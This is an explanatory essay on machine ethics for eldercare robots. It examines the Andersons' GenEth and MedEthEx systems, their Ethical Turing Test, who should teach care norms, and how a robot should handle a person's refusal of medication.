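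If B is the weight of benefit and A the weight of autonomy, the preferred action must have the higher total in both cases:

```
 (1, −2):    B − 2A > 0,    so B > 2A
(−2,  4):  −2B + 4A > 0,    so B < 2A
```

No weights satisfy both lines, because doubling both the benefit and the intrusion doubles the difference between the totals but cannot change its sign. The teacher's verdicts did reverse, which is reasonable because a small benefit may justify a mild intrusion even if twice the benefit does not justify twice the intrusion.

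GenEth's method can fit both verdicts. The negative cases are (−1, 2) and (2, −4), and the differentials can run from −4 to 4. The program starts with a clause that accepts everything. Raising the bound on benefit to 1 shuts out (−1, 2), and raising the bound on autonomy to −3 shuts out (2, −4). The clause still accepts the reminder but has lost the man whom the robot should leave alone. A second clause, with autonomy at least 3 and no condition on benefit, brings him back. The principle is then

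```
benefit ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −3,   or   autonomy ≥ 3
```

GenEth would probably set the benefit bound at 0, the lowest value that excludes (−1, 2). The example uses 1 because a bound of 0 would also accept an intrusion that does no good. GenEth leaves such gaps because it keeps its bounds low. Anderson and colleagues concede that a clause can be speculative where the program has seen no cases, and they rely on later cases to correct it.

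Even with the bound at 1, the principle contradicts itself in one case, when an action is 1 degree better for benefit and 3 degrees worse for autonomy than its alternative. The principle ranks the action higher because it meets the condition on benefit, but also ranks the alternative higher because it is 3 degrees better for autonomy. GenEth guarantees only that a principle fits its training cases, so the teacher would have to judge this new case to resolve the contradiction.

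The four verdicts behind MedEthEx also rule out any fixed set of positive weights. For the patient who refuses the antibiotic, the differentials in favour of accepting the refusal are (−4, −4, 3), with autonomy last, so autonomy must weigh more than four thirds of the other two duties combined. For the patient who refuses chemotherapy, the differentials in favour of trying again are (2, 2, −2), so autonomy must weigh less than the other two combined.

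But the weights fail partly because a score of 2 has to count exactly twice as much as a score of 1. Suppose a designer uses unequal points instead. Respecting a fully autonomous refusal earns 8 points, and respecting any other refusal earns 2. Trying again earns 3 points for preventing some harm or 4 for preventing severe harm, plus 1 for a modest benefit or 3 for a large one. Adding the points then gives MedEthEx's answer in all 18 cases. So the example shows that equal steps and fixed weights are too crude, but it leaves open whether people can weigh the duties on one scale. GenEth's bounds have the advantage that nobody has to find the right points in advance.

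### What happens when verdicts contradict each other

Hal's learning program fails when two cases have the same description but different verdicts. In GenEth, such a contradiction prompts the teacher to name a new feature or to say that one case involves more of an existing feature, which then needs a finer or wider scale.

A teacher might score two cases alike: the man with dementia who wrongly believes he has had his seizure tablet, and the woman who understands the risk and declines her heart drug. In both, notifying somebody comes out at (2, −2) for harm and autonomy. If the teacher then decides that the robot should notify somebody about the man but not about the woman, GenEth would detect the contradiction. She could add a feature for whether the person understands the refusal. She could also extend the autonomy scale to 2, as in MedEthEx, and use the new level for the woman's informed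 decision, or decide that a seizure is the greater harm and give it a 2. These repairs lead to different principles. If she explains the contrast by the severity of the harm, the robot may later report another woman whose informed refusal is more dangerous.

The dialogue helps a careful teacher find out what her verdicts depend on. It could also lead a careless teacher to invent a distinction that only covers up a mistaken verdict, and the robot would keep applying that distinction.

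Anderson and Anderson report the principle that GenEth learned for medication reminding. The robot should notify the overseer if

```
   harm prevention ≥ 1
or benefit ≥ 3
or (harm prevention ≥ −1 and benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1)
```

The numbers are differences between notifying and not notifying. If notifying prevents even slightly more harm than staying quiet, the robot notifies, regardless of the effect on the person's autonomy. The reminder robot would therefore report the religious patient who refuses the antibiotic, while MedEthEx would accept his refusal even though he will probably die.

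The difference is partly justified, because a doctor who receives a report can still accept the refusal, and in MedEthEx's dilemma the health worker already knows about it. But the autonomy scale for reminding runs only from −1 to 1, so it has no separate level for a fully autonomous refusal, even though such a refusal settles half of MedEthEx's cases.

### How the Nao robot ranks its actions

The Andersons later extended this work with Vincent Berenz, a robotics researcher at the Max Planck Institute. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes simulated and real versions of the robot. It can take six actions: charge its battery, remind the patient about medicine, engage a patient who has been still for a long time, warn that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to a position where it waits for tasks.

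The robot chooses an action in three steps. First, it reduces the situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low or the patient has refused medicine. Next, a decision tree, which is a series of questions about those facts, scores every action on seven duties. Finally, the robot ranks the actions using a principle learned through GenEth and carries out the top one.

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives an example in which reminding ranks first. Reminding scores 1 for honouring commitments, and every other action scores −1. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) gives the changed scores after the patient has refused, for a robot that is fully charged and has already given its reminder. The actions appear here from most to least preferable. The two remaining duties,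 to avoid a lack of interaction and to prevent long immobility, score 0 for every action.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait for tasks | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

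The robot warns the patient that it will notify the overseer. Warning ranks above notifying because the two differ only on autonomy, where warning is 1 degree better. If the patient ignores the warning, the robot notifies the overseer. It doesn't remind the patient again, because reminding now ranks last.

The principle ranks warning above waiting for tasks under a clause that requires warning to be at least 1 degree better at preventing harm. The clause also limits how much worse warning may be on some other duties, but its bound for autonomy is −4, the lowest possible value, so no loss of autonomy can rule warning out. Only two of the principle's ten clauses allow an action that is worse at preventing harm, and both require that action to do more against long immobility. A gain in autonomy therefore never makes up for more harm. Once a refusal is scored as harmful, autonomy can affect only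 how the robot intervenes.

None of the robot's ten facts concerns whether the patient understands what he is refusing. According to Scientific American, the earlier reminder robot's patient was assumed to be a competent adult. That assumption removes some hard cases, but not all. MedEthEx's patients were also competent adults, yet their decisions were not fully autonomous in three of its four training cases.

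### Who assigns the numbers?

The principle only ranks actions that somebody has already scored, so judgments made during scoring, such as whether a missed vitamin counts as a harm, can decide the outcome. If the patient has refused a vitamin tablet and a designer judges that missing it does no harm, the harm column in the table contains only zeros. With the other scores and the ten clauses unchanged, waiting for tasks moves to the top of the ranking, and the robot leaves the patient alone.

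Different people have supplied the numbers in different systems. In MedEthEx, the health worker answers questions, and the program converts the answers into scores using knowledge its designers took from ethicists. The first Nao robot used the overseer's estimates of harm and benefit. In the later robot, the scores come from the decision tree, which a program derived from the project ethicist's examples.

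A doctor can judge how dangerous a missed dose is, but it is less clear who can judge that a warning violates autonomy by 1 degree and notifying the doctor by 2. Some patients would welcome the warning as a chance to change their minds, while others might hear it as a threat and prefer a discreet message to the doctor. The scores for doing good are also puzzling, because waiting for tasks gets 1 and warning gets −1, even though the robot warns the patient so that he will take his medicine.

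Anderson and Anderson argue that a robot can justify its choice by citing the clause that decided it and the cases that clause was learned from. In 2018 they and their coauthors acknowledged that the robot could not yet explain its actions, because much of its knowledge, including the link from facts to scores, was only implicit. Liao and colleagues designed a way to make this knowledge explicit. They treat an action's scores as an argument for that action, and a clause that ranks another action higher as an attack on the argument. After the refusal, the argument for warning is the only one that no clause attacks. The robot could then explain that warning was less intrusive than notifying and as good in other respects, but not why a warning counts as 1 degree of intrusion.

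### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons evaluated GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its answers. Ethicists and the program face the same dilemmas, and the program passes if enough of its answers match theirs. The Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminding, treatment reconsideration (the dilemma that MedEthEx addresses), search and rescue, and assisted driving.

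The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. Two features of the test inflate that figure. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement is 95 of 112, or 85%. And about 60% of the questions were training cases, on which GenEth is bound to reproduce the verdicts it received, so on those questions the outside ethicists were checking the verdicts of the project's ethicist.

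About 11 questions were new to GenEth, which makes 44 answers from the four outsiders. The overall figure is not enough to tell how well GenEth did on these questions, because the outsiders' agreement with it could range from 61%, if all 17 disagreements were on new questions, to 100%, if none were. Guessing would match about half of their answers, since each dilemma has two possible actions.

Anderson and Anderson expect better results if they reword the questions to make the ethical features clearer. The new wording might remove misunderstandings, but it could also raise agreement by indicating which features to consider, which is part of what the ethicists ought to judge for themselves.

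The Andersons also report that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the program on every question, and they take this to show a consensus. All five agreed with it on 17 of the 28 questions. The other 11 drew 17 dissenting answers, with at most two per question, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. The project's ethicist never dissented, so on those six questions the four outside ethicists were split two against two, and the majority depended on the project's ethicist.

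Agreement with ethicists is some evidence that a principle is reasonable, but five people are a small sample, and none took part as a patient who would have to live with the robot. Patients, nurses and relatives might make better teachers for some of these choices. The test also compared answers to written dilemmas, so it could not show whether a robot would recognise such a situation in somebody's kitchen or score it correctly.

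### Where ethicists disagree

Treatment reconsideration was the most contested of the four subjects. This raises doubts about MedEthEx, whose training verdicts were supposed to reflect a general consensus on that dilemma. Anderson and Anderson reply that the subject is ethically sensitive, that an autonomous system is less likely to work in that area, and that agreement was clearer on medication reminding. But a robot that tries to persuade someone to take a tablet she has declined faces nearly the same question as the health worker.

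Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They even consider it unwise to let autonomous systems operate at all in a field where ethicists cannot reach a consensus. They expect this to exclude little, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. That seems right about robots that grab or deceive people, but it is less convincing about refusals, where people disagree about how far anyone, human or machine, may press a person for her own good.

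The rule would keep 11 of the 28 test questions from the machine if all five ethicists had to agree, but none if a majority were enough. The Andersons do not set a threshold, though they suggest that a principle's clauses could be given a degree of certainty based on the size of the majority.

The rule is also easier for an adviser to follow than for a robot. MedEthEx can hand a difficult case back to the health worker who asked. A robot alone with a woman who has just refused her medication has to either accept the refusal by leaving her alone or report her by calling a nurse, even if ethicists disagree about which is right. Its designers would have to choose a default for these cases without a consensus of ethicists to base it on.

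## Which norms suit a care setting, and who should teach them?

The Andersons used ethicists' verdicts. Other researchers have asked nurses, members of the public and people who receive care, and the answers differ enough that the choice of teacher affects what a robot does. Choosing a teacher is difficult partly because care involves several kinds of norm, and no single group knows most about all of them.

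### The norms that care needs

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) separates norms from values. Dignity is a value, an ideal that people can achieve in many ways, whereas a norm concerns a specific action in a particular community and context. A norm also has a force, which Malle and colleagues rate from −1 for the strongest prohibition to 1 for the strongest requirement. A robot needs norms because "respect dignity" doesn't specify what to do outside a closed bedroom door.

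Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked people in a Swiss nursing home how a robot should behave when it reminds residents about therapy and walks them there. Most of the behaviours below come from their answers, but the one for truthfulness is an addition because they hardly discussed it.

| Kind of norm | What the robot does |
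|---|---|
| Safety | Slows down and gives a signal before it overtakes a resident in the corridor |
| Consent and privacy | Knocks and asks before entering a room, and avoids talking about health or family in the corridor |
| Truthfulness | Warns a resident who confides in it that it will tell the nurses if she is unwell |
| Dignity | Uses the formal form of address and gives residents time to get ready |
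| Fairness between residents | Helps somebody else during a therapy session instead of waiting outside |
| Deference to staff | Tells the therapist when a resident refuses to come, so that the therapist can decide what to do |

The interviews show why truthfulness belongs on the list. One resident was convinced that anything he told the robot would stay confidential. Caregivers also wanted conversations to be confidential, except for information about residents' physical and mental condition. A robot that followed the caregivers' rule without telling him would deceive him. Another resident wanted to walk back from therapy alone so as not to "burden" the robot too much. A truthful robot would explain that it doesn't get tired.

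### Principles and relationships

A designer can derive many of these norms from principles. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* lists the principles that recur in writing on healthcare robots, namely the four principles of medical ethics and respect for human dignity. Respect for autonomy, for example, means that older people should control whether they use a robot, what data it shares and how much it helps. A designer can easily derive from this the norm that a robot should ask before entering a room.

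Care ethics starts from relationships and needs. Feminist philosophers such as Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed it in contrast to theories that rely on abstract, universal principles. Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, summarise the influential version by Joan Tronto, which divides good care into four phases, each with its own ethical element:

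- **Attentiveness** means noticing what the person really needs.
- **Responsibility** means that somebody takes on the job of meeting the need.
- **Competence** means doing the work well enough to help.
- **Responsiveness** means finding out how the person received the care and whether she now needs something else.

In the medication refusal case, a robot that works from principles, like the Andersons' robot, weighs its options against one another, while a robot designed around care ethics would first try to find out why the woman hasn't taken her tablet. If she finds it hard to swallow, no duties conflict, and the robot should ask a nurse about a liquid version and check later whether that helped. But if she doesn't want the medicine, care ethics doesn't rank her wishes against her health, so the designer still needs a way to do so.

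Van Wynsberghe, a robot ethicist, has turned Tronto's scheme into a design method. Designers describe the setting, the care practice, the people involved and the type of robot, then work out how the robot would affect each ethical element. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* calls this arguably the most developed attempt to apply care ethics to assistive robots. However, *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reported no known empirical study that had followed the method. Yuan and colleagues instead used Tronto's scheme to review 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential care, and concluded that the robots were less attentive than human caregivers and could add to the caregivers' burdens.

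### What people in one nursing home wanted

Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The interviewees first described what mattered to them in each of the robot's six tasks, from receiving the assignment to handing the resident over at the therapy room. They then chose the three most important values for each task from 14 cards, each with a value and its definition. The researchers also held two focus groups, in one of which residents saw a real robot demonstrate different ways of interacting.

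The answers contained 22 values, of which competence came up most often. Autonomy came up less often than safety, probably because it mattered mainly when a resident refused therapy. All the groups agreed that a resident who refuses should have the final say, although everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. The participants thus put autonomy before care, meaning the promotion of her well-being.

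For the walk back, however, caregivers put safety before autonomy. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, but caregivers worried that residents who cannot judge the danger might have an accident. One caregiver said, "In this case, safety comes first." Zhong and Schmiedel cite earlier focus groups run by Heather Draper and Tom Sorell, which also put autonomy first except where safety was at risk. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot negotiate with the resident, accept her decision and notify staff.

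To program the ranking "autonomy before care, but safety before autonomy", a designer must decide whether each risk counts as safety or care. The caregivers treated a fall in the corridor as a matter of safety and a missed therapy session as a matter of care, yet months without therapy could also lead to a fall. Under this ranking, the robot can override the man with dementia when he refuses his seizure tablet only if the designer has classed the tablet under safety rather than care.

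Five residents of one home are also a small sample on which to base a general rule. All five were able to take part in an interview, so their answers may not represent residents with advanced dementia. A member of the care staff sat in on the residents' focus group, which may have made it harder for residents to criticise the staff.

### Do caregivers elsewhere agree?

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed a larger and more varied group. They used an online platform to recruit 298 people with healthcare experience, 152 from the United States and 146 from Mexico and Chile. Participants watched videos of four robots, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, monitored vital signs or helped people walk. They rated each robot on seven-point scales and could add comments on its ethics.

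Ethical ratings were high everywhere, averaging between 5.8 and 6.5. Participants in all three countries wanted robots to be safe, work under human oversight, protect private data and have patients' consent. Many were wary of using robots with children or psychiatric patients, who may not understand what the machine is.

Participants agreed less than it appears, because they used the same words for different things. When US participants wrote about fairness, they tended to mean that a robot shouldn't discriminate because of biased training data. Participants from Mexico and Chile mostly meant that poorer hospitals and patients should be able to afford a robot. The resident in Switzerland who raised fairness meant how the robot divides its time. If a designer asked all of them to label cases as "fair" or "unfair", they would be judging three different things.

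People within the same country also disagreed about dignity. Some participants thought a robot could spare patients the embarrassment of needing another person's help, while others thought being moved by a machine would be degrading. *Generational Differences* notes that many users are reluctant to hand over intimate care entirely to a robot. Londoño and colleagues asked only caregivers, so their study can't show which view patients would take.

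### Ethicists as teachers

Ethicists are practised at noticing when two verdicts don't fit together and at explaining what would reconcile them. GenEth depends on this skill.

In *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024), Misselhorn, a philosopher at the University of Göttingen, doubts that ethicists have the authority to make binding decisions for other people. Misselhorn draws on what John Rawls called the burdens of judgment, the reasons careful and rational people still disagree about ethics. The evidence is often complex, moral concepts are vague, and people weigh the same considerations differently because they have lived different lives. Misselhorn concludes that it would be paternalistic for experts alone to decide what matters in somebody else's care. The Andersons have since tried giving some weight to public opinion, but Misselhorn objects that this only adds the majority's view to the experts'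 and still leaves out the person concerned.

The Andersons could reply that they would already keep machines away from questions on which ethicists disagree. This answers the objection about disagreement but not the one about paternalism, because ethicists might all agree about a woman's care while she disagrees with them. A more modest role for ethicists seems easier to defend. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, suggests that ethicists discuss values critically with older people in focus groups, which uses their skill at questioning without giving them the final say.

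### Care professionals as teachers

Nurses and therapists have learned from experience which approach works for which resident, knowledge that an ethicist or a survey cannot supply. A therapist told Zhong and Schmiedel that staff always try at least twice to motivate a resident, then judge whether a couple more sentences might help. Staff also have to deal with the consequences if the robot makes a mistake.

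But staff have their own interests. In the Swiss study, only caregivers and therapists brought up efficiency. The caregiver who put safety first also pointed out that staff may be unable to find a resident who has gone off alone. If this caregiver labels an unaccompanied walk "wrong", the robot could learn a moral rule from what is partly a staffing problem.

Staff can fairly reply that their time is more than a matter of convenience, since a caregiver searching for one resident cannot help another. But this reason supports a different rule than the risk of a fall does. The robot should offer to walk with a resident who might fall, but it only needs to tell staff where she has gone if the concern is the time spent searching. A care professional who teaches a robot should therefore give a reason with each verdict, and the designer should make sure the cases describe the facts behind that reason.

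### The public as teacher

Asking the public which norms a care robot should follow is appealing because it can give those norms legitimacy. Human norms tend to emerge when many people settle on similar compromises between competing values, and a survey imitates that process at low cost. The resulting rules are also easy to read.

One research team tried this with the medication refusal case. In an online survey, the team described a woman called Annie who refuses her medicine and will develop a particular condition without it. The condition varied across eight versions, from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. For each version, respondents chose which of 12 robot actions were permissible. Six actions affected Annie's privacy, ranging from doing nothing to messaging a list of people chosen by her doctor. The other six affected her autonomy, ranging from accepting her decision to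 restraining her and giving her the medicine by force.

The team analysed answers from 223 people in the United States. In about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition, more than 75% of respondents gave the same answer. The team derived five rules:

- The robot should always repeat its request.
- It should never restrain anyone.
- It should always do something if the patient would otherwise develop acute schizophrenia.
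- It should record the refusal and inform a doctor or a trusted person if the condition is severe.
- It should never restrict a patient's autonomy if the condition is less severe.

The rule against restraint is convincing, since respondents rejected restraint for every condition. The rule about repeating the request is unconvincing because respondents judged only what a robot may do, and someone can find it acceptable to ask Annie again without thinking that the robot has to. The scenario also left out why she refused and whether she understood the risk, so respondents had to guess, which may explain some of their disagreement.

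The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, used a survey to train a physical robot. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes the pilot, in which a robot delivering mail meets a person at a lift that may not have room for both. The 12 versions of the scene varied whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was inside the lift or waiting for it, and whether the person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair. Eight people ranked four responses: give way, do nothing, insist on taking the lift, or explain the errand and ask whether the person is in a hurry. A learning algorithm then tried out responses and received the largest reward for the one people had ranked highest and the largest penalty for the one they had ranked lowest. The researchers installed the result on a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, which could then match its situation to one of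 the 12 scenes and give the preferred response.

For urgent mail, the harder case, respondents preferred the robot to explain and ask, whoever the other person was. For other mail, they wanted it to give way. Eight respondents cannot represent the public, but a care robot that followed their advice would involve the affected person in harder decisions.

A weakness of public surveys is that most respondents will never live or work with the robot. The median age in the survey about Annie was 34, and few respondents worked in health care. Malle and colleagues would address this by taking teachers from the community where the robot will be used. They would first collect a starting set of norms from surveys, interviews, nursing manuals and training materials. The robot would then play a "norm-learning game", in which it proposes what to do in a described situation and community members correct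 it. A nursing robot might already have a norm of being quiet in patients' rooms, and a teacher could add that it should announce itself when it brings medicine. Teachers can also point out that the robot has misread the situation or given a norm too much or too little weight. If conflicting norms are too weak to guide it, the robot could ask a supervisor before breaking any of them.

Experiments by Malle and colleagues support collecting norms locally. The researchers showed 80 people pictures of everyday settings, such as a library and a restaurant, and asked what one is supposed to do or not allowed to do there. Of the 80 requirements people named most often across eight settings, 70 belonged to only one setting. People also listed fewer prohibitions than requirements, which is a reason to let the robot propose bad actions in a text or virtual-reality game, where teachers can reject them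 before they hurt anyone. However, none of the settings was a hospital or care home, and Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the whole system.

### The person who receives care as teacher

Misselhorn argues that the user should teach the robot, because people reasonably differ about what matters in their own care and have to live with the result. The Swiss residents differed even about how the robot should enter their bedrooms. One was content for it to knock and come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission.

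The design has four steps:

1. Researchers interview older people about which values matter to them in care.
2. They write everyday scenarios in which those values conflict, such as how often a robot should check on somebody who isn't moving.
3. Programmers turn the scenarios into a form that the robot can process.
4. The user chooses between options in the scenarios, and the robot works out how she ranks the values.

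The robot applies this value profile to new situations. It would check less often on a woman who values autonomy highly and worries little about her health than on someone with the opposite priorities. She can correct the profile over time and override any decision. Misselhorn calls such a robot a "moral avatar", an extension of the user's own moral character.

In this hybrid approach, the designers fix the list of values and the robot learns how much weight to give each. The list comes from the capability approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which sets out what people need to be able to do and be to flourish, including staying healthy and forming their own idea of a good life. Neither of Misselhorn's papers reports a trial.

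People may have learned to want too little, which is a serious difficulty for the design. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. An old man who feels useless may believe that he doesn't deserve treatment, and a robot that adopted his values would help him neglect himself. Misselhorn's remedy is to discuss such views with older people in interviews and focus groups instead of letting experts decide for them. This would help the designers draw up a good list of values. But each user trains the robot later, at home, perhaps by answering questions on a screen. The list would ensure that the old man's profile includes health, but he could still give it almost no weight.

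Some care ethicists object to the emphasis on autonomy. They argue that care always involves dependence and that people who prize their independence misunderstand what matters in care. Misselhorn answers that this objection is patronising because it dismisses what people in need of care say they want. Her answer is persuasive as long as use of the robot is voluntary, which she also requires.

Misselhorn intends the moral avatar only for people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired and who live in their own homes. That excludes the man with dementia and everyone in a care home. Others might exclude even more people. In *Clinical employment and nursing students' attitudes towards a humanoid social robot*, 475 nursing students strongly agreed that a robot should be adjustable to its user (4.4 out of 5) and that older people should choose which functions to use (4.0), but they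 rated the statement that older people can manage a robot only 1.9. If future nurses doubt that their patients can operate the robot, they may set the values for them.

### When teachers disagree

Better engineering can sometimes reduce a disagreement. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which a robot watches for falls in a bathroom and the older person asks it to stop filming. Medical staff wanted the robot to respect the request out of concern for the person's dignity, but caregivers thought they needed the images to do their job. The findings led to software that analyses the movement of the person's joints without storing camera data. This protects people from being seen undressed, but it doesn't let them refuse monitoring.

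Where no such solution exists, a robot can easily follow a different rule at each bedroom door, so applying the majority's preference there would be a mistake. It makes more sense to divide the teaching by who knows most and who bears the consequences. Residents could teach the robot about privacy, company and forms of address. Clinicians could supply the medical facts, such as how dangerous a missed dose is. Residents and staff would have to decide together how the robot shares its time, since no individual's values can settle that. Public surveys could help set outer limits, such as the ban on restraint.

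When residents can't express their values, someone else has to teach the robot on their behalf. Relatives are the natural choice, but they aren't neutral. In the Swiss study, they objected to giving the robot information about residents' families, partly to protect their own privacy, and two of the three thought the robot should show some authority.

Some disagreements are about whether a robot should provide care at all. The family caregivers in *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* unanimously opposed robot care for their older relatives, and many regarded it as a violation of family values. If they taught the robot, they might label every case "wrong", however well it behaved. No learning method can find a compromise between their opposition to robot care and a neighbour's request for a politer robot, so each family needs to be able to refuse robot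 care.

An institution's convenience is harder to deal with because it can be mistaken for agreement. Malle and colleagues say a norm exists only if enough people in the community follow it and demand it of one another. If the staff of a care home routinely enter bedrooms without knocking, knocking isn't a norm there, and staff playing the norm-learning game might never correct a robot for doing the same. Including residents among the teachers would help, provided they feel free to complain.

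Another safeguard is to record working conditions in the labelled cases. Suppose caregivers forbid a resident to walk back alone on some days and allow it on others, depending on how many caregivers are on duty. If the cases leave out staffing, the verdicts look contradictory, and the designer may settle for a complete ban. With staffing included, an ILP program could learn that residents may not walk back alone when fewer than three caregivers are working. Residents, relatives and inspectors could read that rule and ask the home to hire another caregiver.

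## What should a robot do when a person refuses help?

In the Swiss nursing home, every group wanted a resident who refuses therapy to have the final say. Doctors and nurses apply much the same rule to treatment, provided the person is able to make the decision. When someone refuses a robot's help, the robot therefore has to consider whether she is able to decide and, if she is, how far anyone may go to change her mind.

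### Can the person make this decision?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists four abilities that capacity requires: understanding the facts, weighing them, communicating a decision, and appreciation, which means accepting that the facts apply to oneself. The entry describes a confused elderly woman whose surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She can repeat what they have told her, but she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She may lack the capacity to refuse the amputation, even though she would pass a test that only required her to repeat the facts.

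Clinicians assess a person's capacity separately for each decision because some decisions are harder than others and circumstances affect how well people think. A person with moderate dementia may become more disoriented around strangers, so an unfamiliar robot could make her less able to decide. Many people with dementia can still make some of their own decisions, so a diagnosis alone doesn't show that someone lacks capacity.

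In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* makes several of these ideas law. Carers must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide. The Act's official notes give the examples of finding a place where she feels comfortable and bringing in an expert who can help her express her views. Carers may not treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise. If she does lack capacity, they must act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well.

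A robot should therefore begin by treating a refusal as a decision. It can offer some of the practicable help itself, for instance by speaking more slowly, showing the name of the tablet on a screen or turning off the television. It shouldn't judge whether the person has capacity, because that means deciding whether "when my feet have healed" expresses hope or a loss of contact with reality, and a finding of incapacity transfers the decision to another person. The robot can report what the person said and when, so that a clinician has more to go on than one short visit.

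### When may anyone overrule a refusal?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because one believes it will be good for her.

Soft paternalism allows overriding a person's choice only when the choice may not be informed or voluntary. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks another language, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

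The man with dementia who wrongly believes he has taken his seizure tablet is like the man at the bridge, and a robot that shows him the still-full compartment in his pill dispenser gives him the warning he lacks. The woman who declines her heart drug understands the risk, so only hard paternalism could justify overruling her, and the law rules that out because it protects unwise decisions.

Many cases fall between these two because nobody is sure how well the person understands. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that the riskier a decision is, the more ability a person should need to make it. If a patient will die without a safe treatment, mistakenly refusing it would be far worse for her than mistakenly agreeing to it. Buchanan and Brock would therefore require better understanding and reasoning to accept her refusal than to accept her agreement. Critics object that a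 person's abilities don't change with the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten, and whose skill is the same when a place at chef school depends on the result.

Buchanan and Brock can accept the point about the cook, since their claim is about how much risk of error other people should tolerate. A more serious worry is that a rising standard makes it easy to find a patient incapable whenever she turns down something important. This is less of a worry for a robot, as long as falling short only means that a human comes to talk to her. The standard should also apply when a patient accepts help, because a confused man who accepts a second dose of insulin needs a check as much as one who refuses his first.

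Capacity is also a less demanding standard than the "fully autonomous" decision that MedEthEx required. In several studies, patients with depression did about as well as other people on tests of the four abilities. Yet one of MedEthEx's training verdicts was to try again with a man who refused surgery because he was depressed. Some philosophers consider the tests inadequate, because depression can make a person stop caring about risks to his own life. But nobody has found a principled way to tell good emotional influences on a decision from bad ones without first judging the decision itself. A robot that challenged every refusal influenced by sadness or fear would challenge a large share of refusals.

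### Recording the refusal

Recording the refusal is the least intrusive response. In *Managing medicines in care homes*, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells staff to write down what happened and, if the person will give a reason, why. This matters mainly because the next carer needs to know whether the person has had her dose. Stegner and Mutlu found that caregivers chart anything out of the ordinary because one shift may leave before the next arrives.

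To keep an accurate record, the robot must track which medicine it offered and detect whether the person swallowed it. It must also distinguish between "she said no", "she didn't answer" and "she said later". If it logs all three as refusals, a doctor could conclude that a deaf woman who didn't hear the offer is uncooperative.

### When does reminding become pressure?

A first reminder needs little justification, because the person may have forgotten. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped develop the idea of "nudges", counts reminders as nudges, which influence a choice without removing any option. Defenders of nudges justify them as a way to help people achieve their own goals. Once someone has clearly said that she doesn't want the tablet, another reminder no longer helps her do what she intends.

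There can still be good reason to ask again. PrescQIPP, which advises the National Health Service on prescribing, suggests that staff return after a short interval, while the resident keeps the right to refuse. By then the resident may be less drowsy, or a visitor may have left. So the robot needs some reason to expect a different answer before it asks again. Asking again becomes pressure when it gives the person nothing new to consider and she would agree only because she is tired of being asked.

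Repeated reminders can become pressure sooner when they come from a robot than from a nurse. A nurse has other residents to care for, but a robot can come back every ten minutes all day, and a resident who can't leave her room can't avoid it. If she refuses a dose of medication, one return visit seems a reasonable default, and she could choose a different number.

A robot that only limits its reminders per dose would keep asking twice a day for years after someone has given up a daily medicine for good. NICE advises that, if the resident agrees, staff tell the prescriber about the ongoing refusal and inform the pharmacy so that it stops sending the medicine. A robot should likewise stop its reminders once a capable person has firmly decided against the medicine. The resident and the prescriber can then decide whether the prescription still makes sense.

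### Persuading without manipulating

A robot can try to persuade a person and still respect her autonomy if it gives her true and relevant reasons and leaves the decision to her. To find relevant reasons, it must know why she is refusing and what she wants from the treatment. "This should keep you out of hospital" is a good reason for a woman who dreads hospital, but it doesn't address the problem if she is refusing her tablets because they make her sick.

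The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values, and a robot should correct only the first kind. It can tell a woman who refuses her tablet that skipping it makes the swollen ankles she complains about more likely, but it should not tell her that she ought to care more about living to 95. It must also mention the tablet's drawbacks, because withholding information she has a right to interferes with her autonomy.

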